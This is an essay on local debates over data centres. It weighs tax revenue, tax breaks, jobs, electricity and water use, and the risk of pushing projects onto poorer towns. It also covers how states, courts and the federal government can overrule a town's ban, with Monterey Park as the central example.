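Tax revenue is the best local argument for data centres. Quincy, Washington, used it to replace a hospital, upgrade the high school and help lower residents' property taxes, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. St. Louis expects $432 million over ten years from its project, almost half of it for public schools.

Tax breaks can offset much of this. Cedar Rapids will receive $18 million for its community fund but expects to return about $529 million in property tax to the developer over 20 years. The city could still gain overall, because the project may generate up to $1 billion in property tax and might have gone elsewhere without the rebate. The city has to guess how much of the rebate it needed to offer, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise.

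Most of the jobs are in construction. The St. Louis project should create 1,050 construction jobs but only about 200 permanent jobs on the site, and El Paso and Marysville each expect about 50. Union members at Monterey Park's April hearing said that construction work supports their families. They also thought it unfair to ban projects nobody had yet proposed, since the city could study each one and reject it. That objection is reasonable, but one project had already been moving through the city's usual process for two years without its neighbours knowing.

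Supporters also argue that the country needs data centres. Hospitals, researchers and companies use AI, and some investors present new data centres as a way to compete with China. National need is a good reason to build data centres somewhere, but it only weakly supports building one 500 feet from a home. The argument for such a site becomes stronger if so many towns refuse data centres that developers run short of good sites.

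Opponents worry that data centres will raise electricity bills. The World Resources Institute reports that American data centres use about 5.9 per cent of the country's electricity and could use 20 per cent by 2035. Utilities may spread the cost of new power plants and lines across all their customers. A local ban gives limited protection from these costs, because a data centre in the next town may draw on the same grid.

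Water use varies much more with the design. A large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fair AI-Fueled Data Center Development for Communities* (2026). That is 250 times Lancaster's daily limit. A closed-loop system reuses its cooling water, and air cooling needs very little. A town can therefore address this concern by limiting water use in the permit, if it also requires a meter and public reports. Noise and generator fumes are easier to regulate at the site too, although any mistakes affect the neighbours.

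Other people object to AI as such. Officials told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints about particular projects had recently turned into blanket opposition. One thought the national movement was "largely misinformed or uninformed". Some opponents probably are, but a resident can know how much water a data centre uses and still not want to help an industry that threatens their job. Researchers in community informatics have long accepted that not using a technology can be the right choice. A zoning vote is a crude way to refuse AI, since the AI company will usually find computers elsewhere.

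### Whether refusal moves the cost to a weaker town

Organised towns may push data centres towards places with less money or fewer people able to fight them. The Los Angeles area shows how this could happen. While Monterey Park was banning data centres, the nearby cities of Industry, Vernon, Commerce and Santa Fe Springs were trying to attract them and other industry with faster permits and tax incentives.

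Industry and Vernon have only about 300 permanent residents each. Moving a data centre to an industrial district could expose fewer people to noise. But 16 other cities and unincorporated communities surround Industry, and their residents cannot vote there. Amy Wong, a co-founder of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, expects people across the region to bear the pollution and higher bills.

Wong's group is also campaigning against those proposals, so its opposition is not limited to data centres in its own neighbourhood. Monterey Park was not an especially privileged city, either. Kung thought the developer had seen "a small city full of Asians and Latinos" and expected no resistance. Four neighbouring cities had also adopted moratoria or bans by June, leaving developers with fewer places to build. If enough towns refuse poor terms, the rest can demand better ones.

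None of this helps a poor town that needs the money now and accepts a bad deal. A similar concern has come up within Oakland, where an organiser told the council that if it allowed data centres, they would "go straight to east Oakland", which already has a lot of industry and pollution. A citywide moratorium prevents that for now, but rules that confine data centres to industrial zones could cause it.

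The charge is therefore partly right, but that does not mean Monterey Park should have accepted the project, because accepting it would not have protected the City of Industry from the next developer. Regional or state rules would protect it if they set the same limits on noise and water everywhere and made data centres pay for the power lines they need. Many of the state measures the Federation of American Scientists reviewed deal with who pays. Tracking where developers go after a refusal would also help show how often a poorer town ends up with the project.

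### When states, courts and Washington overrule a town

American towns have only the powers that their states give them. Texas does not let local governments require community benefits agreements, and Tennessee bars them from making one a condition of state incentives or tax breaks. Residents of these states may have to negotiate with the developer themselves.

Courts have also limited local decisions, so a vote like Monterey Park's is not available everywhere. In Frederick County, residents wanted a referendum on the county council's decision to zone 2,614 acres for data centres. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked the referendum, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums, and the county later made the agreement in the table.

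In Saline, Michigan, a township board voted 4–1 against a $16 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle. Construction began after a lawsuit against the township, according to the *Data Center Opposition Playbook*, a campaigners' website. The suit relied on the doctrine of exclusionary zoning, which bars a local government from completely excluding a land use for which there is a proven need. A small township also has to consider the cost of fighting a developer in court, even if its lawyers expect to win.

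States can also be stricter than their towns. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centre permits, which stops even projects that a town might have welcomed. Of the 12 state measures in the Federation of American Scientists' September study, only this order and a South Carolina bill would halt construction across a state. The others mainly concern electricity rates, reporting and environmental review. As the study describes them, none of these would force a town to accept a data centre.

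The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten federal permitting for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. The order did not cancel local zoning on private land such as Saturn Park, but local zoning usually has little force on federal land. Congress could go further and override local bans, including Monterey Park's Measure NDC, which 10,321 people voted for.
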